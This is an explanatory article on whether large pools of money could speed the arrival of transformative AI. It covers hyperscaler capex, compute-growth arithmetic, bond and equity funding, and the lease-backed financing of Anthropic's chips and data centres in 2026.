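# Capital supply and the pace of AI development: could large pools of money bring transformative AI sooner?

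## How money could affect the speed of AI development

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is expensive to develop, and hardware is the largest cost. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, together expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects, roughly three times as much as in 2024. Most of that money is going to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, which relays a count by the New York Times. Spending on this scale raises the question of whether the supply of money determines how fast AI advances, and whether a very large pool of it could bring the most consequential systems sooner.

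Saying that money could bring AI "sooner" requires an end point, which is usually *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, used nearly the same definition in a 2023 forecasting model, with the condition that people deploy the AI widely. There is no agreed test for transformative AI, so any date given for its arrival refers to something that is not precisely defined.

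*Compute* is the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. A *training run* is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers from a large body of data. Researchers measure its compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Frontier labs*, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable models. They rent much of their compute from *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud-computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Meta is also counted as a hyperscaler because of its size, though it has no public cloud business. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is the money these companies spend on chips, buildings, power equipment and other long-lived assets.

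*Liquid capital* is money, or assets quickly sold for money, that an owner can redirect to a new use within months. It differs from wealth, which is the total value of what someone owns on a given date and can fall while yearly investment rises, or the reverse. In the first nine months of 2026, the cash that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated from their operations rose by 29% to a record $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. In October, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares was on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares alone lost nearly $500 billion of value in one day, just after the company had confirmed a capital spending plan of up to $205 billion for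 the year. That loss was more than twice the planned spending, but it took no cash from the company.

The size of a fortune matters less for the pace of AI development than how much of it can be spent each year. A trillion dollars of shares cannot be turned directly into a trillion dollars of data centres. The owner first has to sell the shares or borrow against them, and the buyer or lender has to give up some other use of the money. If many owners sell at once, the price drops. Data centres also need chips and electrical transformers, and the world's factories can make only so many of them in a year.

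### From money to capability and back

The chain begins when a board approves a budget or a lender signs a contract. These commitments can far exceed spending. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of obligations that were mostly leases yet to begin, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of company disclosures (Fitzgerald, 2026).

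The money then has to be spent on building data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, costs an estimated $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. When it opens, labs gain compute, usually by renting it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

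Labs divide their compute between training runs, experiments and serving customers. So far, more compute has tended to produce better models. Models also improve when researchers find better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. Money buys these less directly, by paying for researchers' salaries and for experiments that test new ideas.

Better models bring in revenue and raise expectations of future revenue, which can attract a great deal of money before any customer has paid. Sales at Google's cloud division more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), investors for years rewarded technology companies for heavy AI spending as long as revenues kept rising. By July, investors were becoming less willing to do so. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day after it raised its planned capital expenditure and reported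 that its spending had exceeded the cash from its operations.

Money can speed up AI progress, and progress can attract more money, which makes the historical record hard to interpret. Spending and capability have risen together, but this would have happened if either effect were at work alone or, most likely, if both were. The correlation alone is not enough to determine the size of either effect.

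### The arithmetic of compute growth

One link in the chain does allow exact bookkeeping. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute that each dollar buys:

$$C = S \times q$$

Here $C$ is compute in FLOP, $S$ is spending in dollars and $q$ is FLOP per dollar. If each grows by a steady factor every year, the growth factors multiply in the same way, so $g_C = g_S \times g_q$. Epoch AI's 2023 model calculated the FLOP available in each future year this way, from projections of investment and hardware prices.

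Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, with figures updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys grows by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to Epoch's direct estimate of 5. The match is somewhat closer than one would expect from these data, since the compute trend starts in 2020, while the chip figure starts in 2023 and covers all AI chips sold, not just those used in the largest training runs.

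Spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, where growth factors that multiply can be added ($\ln 3.5 / \ln 5.2 \approx 0.76$). Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute over the longer period since 2010 to higher spending, and a smaller part to better hardware.

If spending on the largest runs stopped growing but chips kept improving at the same pace, compute per run would grow 3.3-fold over three years, compared with 125-fold on the present trend. Reaching 125-fold through better chips alone would take about twelve years. This is the simplest argument that money matters to AI timelines, but it assumes that $q$ stays the same when $S$ changes. The identity doesn't justify that assumption, because it is true by definition, whatever causes $S$ and $q$ to change. A rush of buyers can push up chip prices, in which case $q$ falls as $S$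 rises and part of the extra money buys no additional compute. Rising component prices were part of the reason Meta raised its capex plan in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Over a longer period, large orders could instead raise $q$ by paying for better chip designs and new factories.

Individual training runs have also grown because labs let them run for longer. In a breakdown of the trend since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew by about 1.69 times a year, the duration by 1.53 times and the speed of the hardware by 1.41 times. Whether duration is a separate factor in the identity depends on what "spending" covers. If $S$ is the purchase price of the machines, duration is a separate factor, because the same machines do three times as much work in nine months as in three. Epoch's estimates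 of training costs instead count the share of the hardware's working life that each run uses up, plus energy. A longer run already costs more on that measure, so a separate factor for duration would count it twice.

The accounting convention affects how much money labs have to raise. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, runs reach that limit around 2027 (with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029). Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives growth of about 2.5 times a year in the value of the hardware behind each run. Once runs stop getting longer, that value would have to grow by the full 3.5 times a year to keep compute on its present path.

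### How much the largest companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, by a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. After their first-quarter results in April 2026 their plans for the year came to as much as $725 billion. The companies have revised the plans since then, mostly upwards, and Fitzgerald's tally shows the path:

| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | As of July | As of October |
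|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. They need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter to meet their plans. That is about what they spent in the third quarter, so the October total looks attainable.

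Other published totals differ mainly because they count different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and gives a total of up to $828 billion. The research firm TrendForce counts nine American and Chinese cloud companies and forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Definitions of capex also vary. A German market report, *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, gives the same four companies only $357.5 billion in 2025 and $679.2 billion in 2026, and warns that its source apparently uses a narrower definition for Microsoft. Growth rates are therefore reliable only when calculated from totals that cover the same companies and define capex the same way.

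None of these totals measures AI compute alone. Amazon's capex includes spending on its retail business. But capex can also leave out capacity that a company rents. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready.

Even so, the identity roughly holds for the industry as a whole. Epoch estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5 times a year. Dividing by the gain in performance per dollar implies that spending grows by about 1.7 times a year, close to the rise of nearly 80% in the four companies' capex. The cost of frontier training runs has grown faster, at 3.5 times a year. If both rates hold, the largest runs are taking a rising share of the industry's compute, and part of their growth comes from that rising share rather than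 from growth in the total. The share can't rise indefinitely, and once it stops rising, frontier runs can grow only as fast as the total.

### Three separate questions about money

"Does money set the pace of AI?" can mean at least three things: whether a lack of money slows AI now, whether more money would speed it up, and whether a withdrawal of money would slow it down. These questions can have different answers because money is only one of the inputs to AI development.

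A bakery's only oven is full all day, and its owner has some spare cash in the bank. The oven is the *binding constraint*, the input whose increase would raise output now, while more of the other inputs alone would not. With another thousand dollars, the owner can't bake more bread this week, but she may be able to next season if she orders a second oven and the maker can deliver it. Losing money doesn't reduce output unless she loses so much that she can't pay for flour, in which case output falls the same day.

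A crude formula has the same shape. Let $M$ be the money available this year, $a$ the progress that each dollar would support if nothing else ran short, and $K$ the most progress that the available chips, power and skilled people allow. Then

$$\text{progress} = \min(aM, K)$$

When $aM$ is well above $K$, small changes in money make no difference. When the two are equal, more money adds nothing, but less money reduces progress proportionally. Real inputs can partly replace one another, so the shift between these effects is more gradual, but a cut in money still slows progress more than an equal increase speeds it up.

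Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that a lack of money is not slowing AI now, at least for the richest companies. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity. In an August case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. That conclusion predates the autumn fall in technology shares and does not apply to every borrower. By late November, investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. At that yield, money may well be the binding constraint for CoreWeave.

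Whether more money would speed up AI depends on who receives it and over what period. A lab with new funds can outbid a rival for chips that already exist, which speeds up the lab but may do little for the field. To speed up the field, the money has to raise $K$ by paying for memory factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports an analysis for the credit-rating agency Moody's, which found that buyers had already reserved nearly all AI memory for 2027 and 2028. More money could therefore have no effect this year and still have a large effect by 2030.

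A withdrawal of money could slow AI even if nobody is short of it today. Moody's analysts expected that higher financing costs might eventually restrain spending, especially at companies with less financial room. Many investors expected cuts sooner. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, reported in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% thought that at least one hyperscaler would announce a capex cut within six months. The effect on AI would come later than the announcement, because installed chips would keep running and companies would still have to pay under signed contracts. The lost compute would mostly be in later years, from data centres that were not yet under construction when the cut was announced.

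## Which pools of capital pay for AI, and how quickly they can move

At first, the companies that build AI data centres paid for them out of their own earnings. They began to borrow heavily in 2025, and in 2026 SpaceX and Anthropic also sold shares to the public. Each new source of money has brought in investors whose rules about what they may own limit how much they can provide in a year.

### The hyperscalers' own cash

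*Operating cash flow* is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs, and *free cash flow* is what remains after capital expenditure (capex). Managers can redirect this money faster than they can raise money from outside, since no lender or new shareholder has to agree. Amazon's capex rose from $54.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $77.3 billion in the third, according to Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge.

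Strong cash flow spared the hyperscalers from borrowing much, at least until 2026, according to the US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, as summarised by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. But operating cash has grown more slowly than spending. In the first nine months of 2026, it rose by 29% at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, while capex at the first four is on course to rise by nearly 80% over the year. By the end of September, those four had spent almost as much on capex as all five companies had generated in operating cash.

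Amazon's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital spending. In the twelve months to September, they brought in $168.3 billion, but free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026, third-quarter results). Amazon therefore spent about $1.25 on capital projects for every dollar of cash its operations brought in.

By coincidence, Freedom Bunker also gives $42.4 billion as Amazon's *operating* cash flow for the third quarter alone. Capex, net of incentives and the proceeds of asset sales, was $75.9 billion, which leaves a shortfall of $33.5 billion in three months. The twelve-month totals are consistent with this. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives an outflow of only $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June. That total worsened by $34.8 billion when the latest quarter replaced the same quarter of 2025, so free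 cash flow must have been that much lower in the latest quarter than a year earlier.

Alphabet also burned through more cash in the third quarter, after buying over $51 billion of property and equipment (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Neither Alphabet nor Amazon is short of money in the ordinary sense, and Amazon's operating profit was its highest ever as a share of sales. But any further increase in Amazon's capex will have to be funded by faster growth in cash flow, existing savings, or outside investors. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

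### Equity for the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have no large, profitable older business to fund them, so they have sold stakes in themselves. The usual buyers of stakes in private companies are venture capital and private equity funds. These funds can wait for an unprofitable company to grow because their investors commit money for years. But few of them can put tens of billions of dollars into one company.

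Much of OpenAI's money came from other companies. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has provided about $65 billion and the chip designer Nvidia about $30 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic reportedly raised $65 billion the same year, before its listing.

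OpenAI had more trouble with its next private round, which it was considering in September ahead of any listing. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By mid-November OpenAI had reportedly raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, half of the $30 billion it first sought. Some investors may have been saving their cash for Anthropic's listing the following week, so the shortfall is weak evidence that private money is running out. It does show that even a lab with fast-growing sales can need two months to raise much less than it wanted.

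Selling shares on an exchange opens a lab to a much wider group of buyers, including the many funds that may own only listed shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) ranks this as the largest such sale in history, with SpaceX's June listing at $75 billion. SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion, after its banks exercised an option to sell extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Some of Anthropic's existing shareholders also sold shares, and the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Israel National News puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at about $5 billion. At that rate the money would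 last about four years, or about two at the higher published figure of nearly $10 billion.

The price investors will pay can change within days. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). When the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, the valuation under discussion dropped to $1.2–1.3 trillion. Two weeks later Anthropic sold its shares above the range it first proposed. OpenAI may list as early as 2027, and the amount it raises will depend heavily on which month it lists.

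Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. Several of these investors sell chips or computing to Anthropic. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, calls such arrangements "circular financing", because the lab uses the investor's money to rent or buy compute from the investor. He put the total equity that hyperscalers and chipmakers have invested in labs and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. If Amazon invests a billion dollars in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, an estimate of the capital supply that includes both Amazon's cash flow and Anthropic's fundraising counts the same billion twice.

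### Bonds and the 2026 surge in borrowing

A bond is a loan that investors can resell. Bonds rated at least BBB− by S&P or Fitch count as *investment grade*, meaning the agency judges the borrower reliable, according to the German market report *KI-Anleihen* (2026). Riskier bonds are called *high-yield*. The rating affects how much money a borrower can raise, because many insurers, pension funds and bond funds have rules requiring them to hold mostly investment-grade debt.

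Bonds have been the hyperscalers' main source of outside finance, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to a November Federal Reserve report described in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Such borrowing made up about 31% of all investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

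Other counts of AI borrowing are much lower, mostly because they cover fewer borrowers or fewer kinds of debt. The Federal Reserve includes structured credit and project finance along with ordinary corporate bonds. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* uses data from the financial information company LSEG and covers only the bonds of five hyperscalers. The forecasts for 2027 differ just as widely:

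| Who is counting | What they count | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Debt for advanced computing | over $680 billion by October | none |
| LSEG | Investment-grade bonds of five hyperscalers | $370.7 billion to 4 November | none |
| JPMorgan | Investment-grade bonds of AI-focused companies worldwide | $368 billion for the year | $450 billion |
| Fitch | US bonds of five hyperscalers | $277 billion to 11 November | about $280 billion |
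| Goldman Sachs | Bonds as a share of hyperscalers' capex | about 35% | 35%, or about $420 billion |

JPMorgan's figures come from Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), which also gives Goldman's forecast of $1.2 trillion for hyperscalers' AI capex. Goldman's 35% of that is the $420 billion. Fitch assumes that the companies will borrow only 25% of what they spend. Analysts expect the five to spend about $1.13 trillion in 2027, according to a second report also headlined *KI-Anleihen* (2026), and a quarter of that is $282 billion. Most of the gap between Fitch and Goldman therefore comes from their different assumptions about what share of the spending will be borrowed, which the companies will decide.

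Highly rated companies can raise this money within days. In early November, while technology shares were falling, Meta sold $25 billion and €9 billion of bonds, Microsoft $25 billion, Oracle $10 billion and Alphabet €6 billion. Of the debt that hyperscalers issued in 2026, 61% runs for more than seven years and 28% for more than twenty, so this money can stay in a data centre for years after investor sentiment changes.

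High-yield debt supplies much less. JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise $65 billion in 2027 through leveraged finance, which is debt for risky or already indebted borrowers. It expects another $25–35 billion from *securitised* products, which give investors a claim on the income from a group of assets such as rented data centres. In an early tally for 2026, bespokeinvest's *Tracking Data Center Debt* counted 26 securitised data-centre deals, worth $17.5 billion in total.

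### Private credit, institutional investors and governments

*Private credit* is lending by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or through public bond markets. A private lender can negotiate terms with a borrower that has no credit rating, and can finance a single building. Fortune (2025) noted that lenders were competing to fund data centres in late 2025, although owners would need to refinance many of the loans within three to five years. S&P Global reported that investors' demand exceeded the supply of good projects. If so, more money would mostly have raised the price of data centres.

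Less than a year later, parts of this market had tightened. Share prices had recently fallen for business development companies, funds that lend to smaller firms and often sell shares to individuals. According to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report, funds were limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than arriving. These problems affect private funds that promise regular withdrawals more than funds whose investors have committed money for a fixed term.

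Life insurers and pension funds owe payments decades ahead, so long-term bonds suit them. Capital requirements discourage insurers from owning risky debt. Even so, life insurers own some of the riskier debt behind data centres, as do high-yield bond funds and business development companies, according to Lichtenberg. Banks lend directly and finance other lenders. The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities, though only part of that is for AI.

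*Sovereign wealth funds*, which invest on behalf of states, don't have to repay depositors on demand, so they can hold stakes in private companies for decades. They too usually have limits on risk and on how much of any one company they may own. Much of their money reaches AI through the same share sales, bonds and private funds that other investors use. A government can also pay directly with grants, tax relief or public contracts, but a legislature normally has to approve the budget. In the third quarter of 2026, direct incentives and equipment sales together covered only about $1.4 billion of Amazon's $77.3 billion of capex, although the $1.4 billion leaves out most tax relief.

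These pools overlap. A pension fund's billion dollars in a private credit fund is part of the assets of both, so adding up total assets would greatly overstate the money available. Recent yearly flows are a better guide:

| Pool | Recent or forecast flow | Source | Usual limits on the owners | Time needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $542.9 billion at five companies, January to September 2026 | Reuters analysis | Running costs, dividends, shareholders' patience | Weeks |
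| Private stakes in labs | OpenAI: $122 billion in March 2026, $15 billion in November | Asianet Newsable | Few investors can provide tens of billions; stakes are hard to resell | Months |
| Share listings | SpaceX: $85.7 billion in June 2026; Anthropic: $81.3 billion in November | Israel National News | Caps on each company's share of a fund | Months, and only when markets are receptive |
| Investment-grade bonds | $370.7 billion from five hyperscalers, to 4 November 2026 | Reuters | Minimum ratings, caps on each borrower | Days |
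| High-yield and securitised debt | $90–100 billion forecast for 2027 | Bloomberg | Fewer funds may buy it | Days to months |
| Private credit | Hard to measure, as of November 2026 | Lichtenberg | Withdrawals by investors, loans that are hard to resell | Weeks to months |
| Insurers and pension funds | Mostly within the bond and private credit totals | – | Capital rules, minimum ratings, long-term obligations | Days to buy bonds, often years to change policy |
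| Sovereign wealth funds | Mostly within the equity and debt totals | – | Mandates from the state that owns them | Months |
| Governments | At most $1.4 billion of Amazon's capex, third quarter of 2026 | Freedom Bunker and CNA | Legislatures and budget rules | Often a year or more |

### Why trillions in savings yield much less each year

Most of a large fund's money is already invested. To buy AI assets, the fund can use new contributions, interest and repaid loans, or it can sell something else. Let $A$ be its total assets and $w$ the share it holds in AI. If prices stay the same, its AI holdings grow in a year by about

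$$\Delta H \approx w\,\Delta A + A\,\Delta w$$

Suppose that a group of funds has $10 trillion, grows by 4% a year from new savings and keeps 5% of its money in AI. New savings then provide $20 billion a year for AI. If the funds raise the AI share to 6%, they can finance a one-time burst of another $100 billion. The next year, they provide only about $25 billion, or a quarter of one per cent of their assets, unless they raise the share again.

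This makes 2026 a poor guide to later years. AI companies' share of new investment-grade debt rose roughly fivefold in three years, and investors who started with little AI debt had room to buy. Once they hold as much as their rules allow, their purchases have to slow, because they can buy more only as their portfolios grow or borrowers repay them.

Repayments of old bonds are a large source of money for new ones. Fitch says about $400 billion of bonds from investment-grade US non-financial companies will fall due in 2027, and about $500 billion in 2028. New issuance came to $940 billion in the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, a full year's issuance would total about $1.13 trillion, and the repayments due in 2027 would cover just over a third of it. Investors would have to find the rest from interest, new savings or sales of other assets.

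Limits on how much a fund can lend to one company can take effect well before the market as a whole runs out of money. Many bond funds are allowed to hold only a few per cent of their assets in any one company's debt. So a pension fund with plenty of cash may be unable to buy another Meta bond but still be free to lend to a railway. Five companies issue about a fifth of US investment-grade bonds, so these limits are more likely to matter than a general shortage of savings.

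### Is the bond market close to its limit?

According to Bloomberg, JPMorgan's strategists expect debt markets to approach their capacity in 2027, leaving hyperscalers to finance more of the build-out from their own cash. The strategists still expect borrowing to grow, but more slowly than spending. They forecast that investment-grade bonds for AI will rise by 22%, from $368 billion to $450 billion, while AI capex nearly doubles to $1.4 trillion. The bonds would fall from about half of capex to about a third. The bank calls its estimate "highly tentative".

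The figures for 2026 show no sign of a market near a hard limit, such as failed bond sales or other companies being unable to borrow. US companies had issued $1.88 trillion of investment-grade bonds by 4 November, about $300 billion more than a year earlier. Companies other than the five hyperscalers borrowed roughly $1.5 trillion in both years, if Fitch's figure of $108 billion for the hyperscalers in 2025 is a fair guide. AI borrowing therefore seems to have added to other borrowing instead of replacing it. Investors also ordered more bonds than were for sale, according to a strategist at Crossmark Global Investments quoted by Reuters. S&P Global Ratings (2026) expects demand to remain sufficient in 2027, though it forecasts that global bond issuance will grow by only 2.7%.

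Bond prices give some support to JPMorgan's view. A bond's *spread* is the extra interest the borrower pays above a safe government bond, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. According to a Bank of America analyst, the spread on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds widened by about 50 basis points in 2026, compared with about 20 for strong industrial companies without a link to AI. In October, AI companies paid about 115 basis points above government bonds, while the average for US investment-grade companies was 78 (정, 2026, *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*). Meta's longest bond in November had a spread of 220 basis points, about 90 more than a comparable bond in April. Spreads would rise like this if investors were nearing the limit of how much debt they want to hold from a few companies, but worries about whether AI will pay off would also raise them.

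For the hyperscalers, the added cost is still small. An extra 50 basis points on $370.7 billion of bonds comes to about $1.9 billion a year, or around 0.25% of their planned capex for 2026. The head of investment-grade credit at the investment manager AllianceBernstein saw no sign that higher borrowing costs were restricting fundraising, since much of the money goes to technology companies that are less sensitive to interest rates.

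Barr has observed that weaker companies that depend on outside money now pay much more for it and are turning to more complex loans secured on their assets. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032, for example, traded at 74.9% of their face value in November. Insuring its debt against default for five years cost 1,314 basis points a year, compared with 356 for Oracle.

The effect of an extra dollar of savings depends on who borrows it. If it buys Amazon or Meta bonds, it slightly lowers the company's interest bill and probably changes its building plans very little. If it goes to a company like CoreWeave, it may pay for equipment that the company could not otherwise afford, although a richer company might have bought the same chips. The available figures don't show how much of an average extra dollar would go to each kind of borrower.

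Even a sudden shortage of bond buyers would take time to affect the amount of compute, because companies have already paid for much of what they will build in 2027. JPMorgan's strategists say that "funding in 2027 is really for 2028".

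## How long-term contracts turn savings into chips and data centres

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to the project, much of it in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic signed long leases, and other companies borrowed against its promise to pay the rent.

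### How a lease becomes a loan

Banks, insurers and private credit funds want predictable payments, and a young lab has no long record of profits to offer them. A lease gives them a fixed schedule of payments, plus equipment or a building to sell if the payments stop. A typical deal works like this:

1. The lab signs a lease for several years and agrees to pay whether or not it uses the equipment.
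2. The organisers set up a *special purpose vehicle* (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction and holds its assets, contracts and debts apart from those of its sponsors.
3. The SPV borrows from investors. The equipment is the *collateral*, the property that lenders can claim if the SPV doesn't repay them.
4. The SPV buys the chips, or builds the data centre, and leases it to the lab.
5. The SPV uses the lab's rent to pay interest and repay the debt.

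A supplier often adds a *backstop*, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the tenant stops paying. The supplier sells more when the lab gets more compute, so it has a reason to take on the risk. It pays nothing up front and may never have to pay.

Lenders rely on the lab's duty to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). But Anthropic's agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, mostly allow cancellation at 90 days' notice. Such a contract would give a lender much less reason to finance a data centre.

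Chips and buildings need different loans. A guide to data-centre finance published by Mondaq separates the *shell*, meaning the land, building, power connection and cooling, from the chips and servers inside, which are worth almost four times as much. The hardware has a useful life of at most five years, so lenders want the rent to repay nearly all of the debt in that time. A building lasts much longer, so its loan can too.

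Even when savings are plentiful, infrastructure lenders want a signed tenant before they commit money, and tenants want to know that a site will have permits and a grid connection before they sign. Until then, developers have to use their own money or more expensive private credit. A finished building earns little or nothing until it has power, has passed its tests and contains working computers. Moody's warns that delays between these stages are a growing risk for lenders, although in many new projects the tenant bears the cost of delay or has to start paying rent on a fixed date.

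### Anthropic's chips

The larger part of Anthropic's project is a five-year lease of more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. Funds managed by Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion of debt to an SPV called AI XPV Platform. The SPV buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Its debt has three *tranches*, or layers, with different claims on the rent and the racks:

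| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from the sale goes to the A1 and A2 investors first, and Broadcom then covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Suppose the SPV owed $30 billion to the A1 and A2 investors and $4.5 billion to the B investors. If the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 investors would receive all of it, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion, and the B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B investors would recover $2 billion.

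The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could sell after a default. A late delivery also delays the spending, however willing the lenders are to lend.

The A2 investors accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B investors. They have two advantages, Broadcom's backstop and the right to be repaid first. If $b$ is the part of the gap due to the backstop and $s$ the part due to earlier repayment, then

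$$b + s = 8.5 - 5.75 = 2.75$$

Lenders value being repaid first, so $b$ must be less than 2.75, but we can't tell how much less from the interest rates alone. On $24 billion, the upper bound is $660 million a year.

This is a limit on how much the backstop lowered the interest rate. The backstop may have mattered more for how much Anthropic's project could raise. Investors supplied $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but it is unknown whether they would have supplied all $34.5 billion on those terms, and they might well have demanded more than 8.5%.

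### Anthropic's data centres

The chips also need buildings. Five projects have raised about $15.2 billion of debt for data centres that Fluidstack, a company that provides and operates data-centre capacity, will rent and then lease to Anthropic. The table gives each site's *critical IT load*, the power available to the computers themselves:

| Project | Sponsor | Critical IT load | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
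|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

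Debt across the five sites averages $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about a third of the debt that financed the first gigawatt or so of TPUs. Debt per gigawatt is an imperfect measure of building costs, because developers may pay different shares of those costs from their own funds.

At Lake Mariner, four companies each take on a different risk. TeraWulf has promised to fund completion of the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is ready, under a ten-year lease that can be extended twice, by five years each time. Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

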